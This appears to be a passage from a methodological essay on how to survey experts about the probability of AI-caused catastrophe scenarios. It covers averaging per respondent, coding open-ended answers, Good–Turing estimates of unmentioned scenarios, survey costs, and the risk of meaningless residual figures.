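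An existing panel, LEAP, could run part of this survey. It repeats questions to the same experts. Its eighth wave asked again about AI's impact on society by 2040, a question from its first wave in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If all of the roughly 340 experts answered and half saw each list, the smallest detectable difference between the lists would be about 6 points. With 75 new recruits divided between the two lists, it would be about 13 points, which might still be enough to detect an effect as large as the 19-point gap in the experiment with doctors. However, LEAP could not measure the trend since 2020 because its experts come from a different population.

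### Total risk, means and full distributions

The total-risk question lets analysts calculate the absolute risk from unlisted scenarios. A made-up example shows why they have to do this for each respondent before they average:

| | Total risk | Share for "other" | Risk from unlisted scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Second respondent | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Mean | 26% | 27% | 1.5% |

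Multiplying the two means gives 26% × 27% = 7%, more than four times the correct average and far above either person's estimate.

Researchers should publish means as well as medians, so that readers can add up the means to calculate the fixed-baseline residual. This works only if everyone answered every question. If people skipped some options, the researchers should report how many people answered each one, and the means for those who answered them all.

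A few extreme answers can move a mean. If one of 75 respondents changes her answer from 20% to 95%, the mean rises by one point. The full distribution shows when this has happened, and whether a mean of 10% for Box 2 comes from widespread moderate concern or from half the respondents answering 20% and the rest zero. In such a small field, an unusual set of answers could identify the person who gave it, so respondents should decide in advance whether the researchers may publish their individual answers. For those who refuse, the researchers can publish only a chart for the whole group.

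### Coding the descriptions

Two coders should read the descriptions from Box 1 independently and decide whether each one is new, a variation on a listed scenario or a mixture of several. They should not know who wrote a description or which list that person saw. The coders apply the same rules to every description, whereas in 2020 each respondent decided what each category covered. Researchers can then publish two residuals, one based on respondents' own answers and one that counts the variations under the listed scenarios.

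Using two coders shows how much the results depend on one coder's judgment. If they agree on only 25 of 40 descriptions, the categories are too vague to support a precise trend. The coders can discuss their disagreements or ask a third person to decide, much as Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* describes.

The coders should also record the date and whether they could find a public account of each scenario. A scenario that nobody had published in 2027 may be famous by 2030, and a later reader might assume it was always well known. If the team has access to the comments from 2020, the same coders should read them mixed in random order with the new ones, so that the team doesn't mistake a difference between coders for a change in respondents' ideas.

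Some people will leave the description blank. Between 3% and 52% of respondents skipped each of Pew's open questions. If someone puts probability in Box 1 without describing a scenario, coders should keep it in a separate category, since they can't tell whether it refers to a new scenario or a variation on an old one.

### Estimating how many ideas are still missing

The descriptions also allow researchers to estimate how likely the next one is to contain a scenario that nobody else in the survey has mentioned. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing. Linguists use it to estimate how likely the next word in a text is to be one they have not seen before. The calculation needs only two counts:

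P(next mention is new) ≈ scenarios mentioned exactly once / all mentions

Suppose respondents mention unlisted scenarios 40 times, and 10 of the scenarios come up only once. The chance that the next mention will describe a new scenario is about 10/40, or 25%. This estimate comes from treating each of the 40 mentions in turn as the latest. In 10 of those cases, none of the other 39 mentions describes the same scenario, so the latest one would have been new.

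*Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* tests the estimate's accuracy by drawing 100 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in each of five trials. Between 84 and 96 numbers came up exactly once per trial, so the estimated chance that the next number would be new ranged from 84% to 96%. The true chance was between 90% and 91% each time. An estimate from 40 descriptions would also be rough.

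The method assumes that the mentions are independent. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* warns that this assumption may fail for counts of animals that move in herds. It may also fail for AI researchers, who read the same essays and talk to the same colleagues. Suppose 12 of the 40 mentions describe one scenario that people in a single office discussed the week before. Counting those 12 as one mention leaves 29 mentions, 11 of which are of scenarios mentioned only once, and raises the estimate from 25% to 38%.

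The result also depends on how finely the coders divide ideas. If they decide that two of the 10 single mentions describe the same scenario, only eight are left and the estimate falls to 20%. Researchers therefore need to use the same coding rules each year.

The estimate measures variety among respondents' ideas. If it fell from 25% to 5%, asking more people like them would add few new scenarios. The estimate could fall because the field has covered the possibilities well, or because its members have come to think alike.

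It does not measure the probability of an unimagined catastrophe. A scenario that nobody has thought of cannot be the next one mentioned, however likely it is to happen. How often people mention a scenario is also weak evidence of its probability. Ten scenarios mentioned once each could together account for 0.1% or 10% of the probability.

Interviewers often stop when new answers contain few or no new ideas, a point known as saturation. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* suggests that the ideas people mention most often or first may be a better guide to when to stop, because researchers usually want the most important ideas rather than all of them. That advice suits a search for overlooked dangers less well, since a scenario only one person has noticed could be serious.

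### Costs

Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, argue that a few open questions add little time or expense to a computerized survey, and that people are willing to answer them. They also describe saving effort by asking only a random subset of respondents to explain their answers. This would suit a large panel, but in a survey of 75 people it would leave too few descriptions to analyze.

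Respondents' time is scarcer than money. LEAP's surveys take a median of 44 minutes, according to Murphy and colleagues, and the people who could answer questions about AI catastrophe scenarios also receive other requests. Each added question makes them less likely to return for the next round, and losing them would weaken the most useful comparison.

Keeping the 2020 list also means keeping its flaws, including overlapping scenarios, the misleading name "Superintelligence" and the broad definition of catastrophe. The updated list can correct the first two. Correcting the definition in the main question would make comparison with 2020 impossible, but the survey could include a follow-up question on whether respondents had counted catastrophes that better AI would have prevented.

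### Whether Box 2 invites meaningless numbers

A critic could object that people will write a number in any box they are given. Schuman and Presser asked the public for opinions on proposed laws that few people could have known about, and roughly 30% gave one. They guessed what each law was and judged it on that basis. Similarly, respondents may put 5% or 10% in Box 2 because it looks like a sensible figure for something they can't describe.

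Giving people a way to decline reduces the problem. When Schuman and Presser added a "no opinion" option, the share giving an opinion on the obscure laws fell to 10% or less, according to Kalton and Schuman. In another experiment, described by Effortmark, 6.8% of people volunteered that they didn't know whether courts were too harsh on criminals, but 29% said they didn't have enough information when the question offered that option. Respondents can decline to fill in Box 2 by leaving part of their answer unassigned. Some will do this just to save effort, so the survey will lose a few real opinions along with the guesses.

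The objection also applies to the single "other" option from 2020, which mixed any such guesses with known scenarios. A critic who considers Box 2 meaningless can ignore it and use Box 1, but can't separate the guesses from the known scenarios in the 2020 figure.

Researchers can also test whether the figures in Box 2 reflect a stable opinion by asking some respondents the question again after a month in which no important new threat model has appeared. If most people who gave high figures the first time do so again, the answers reflect a lasting difference in outlook, although that outlook could still be wrong. If the correlation between the first and second answers is close to zero, the critic is right about this question, and researchers should not use Box 2 to measure change.
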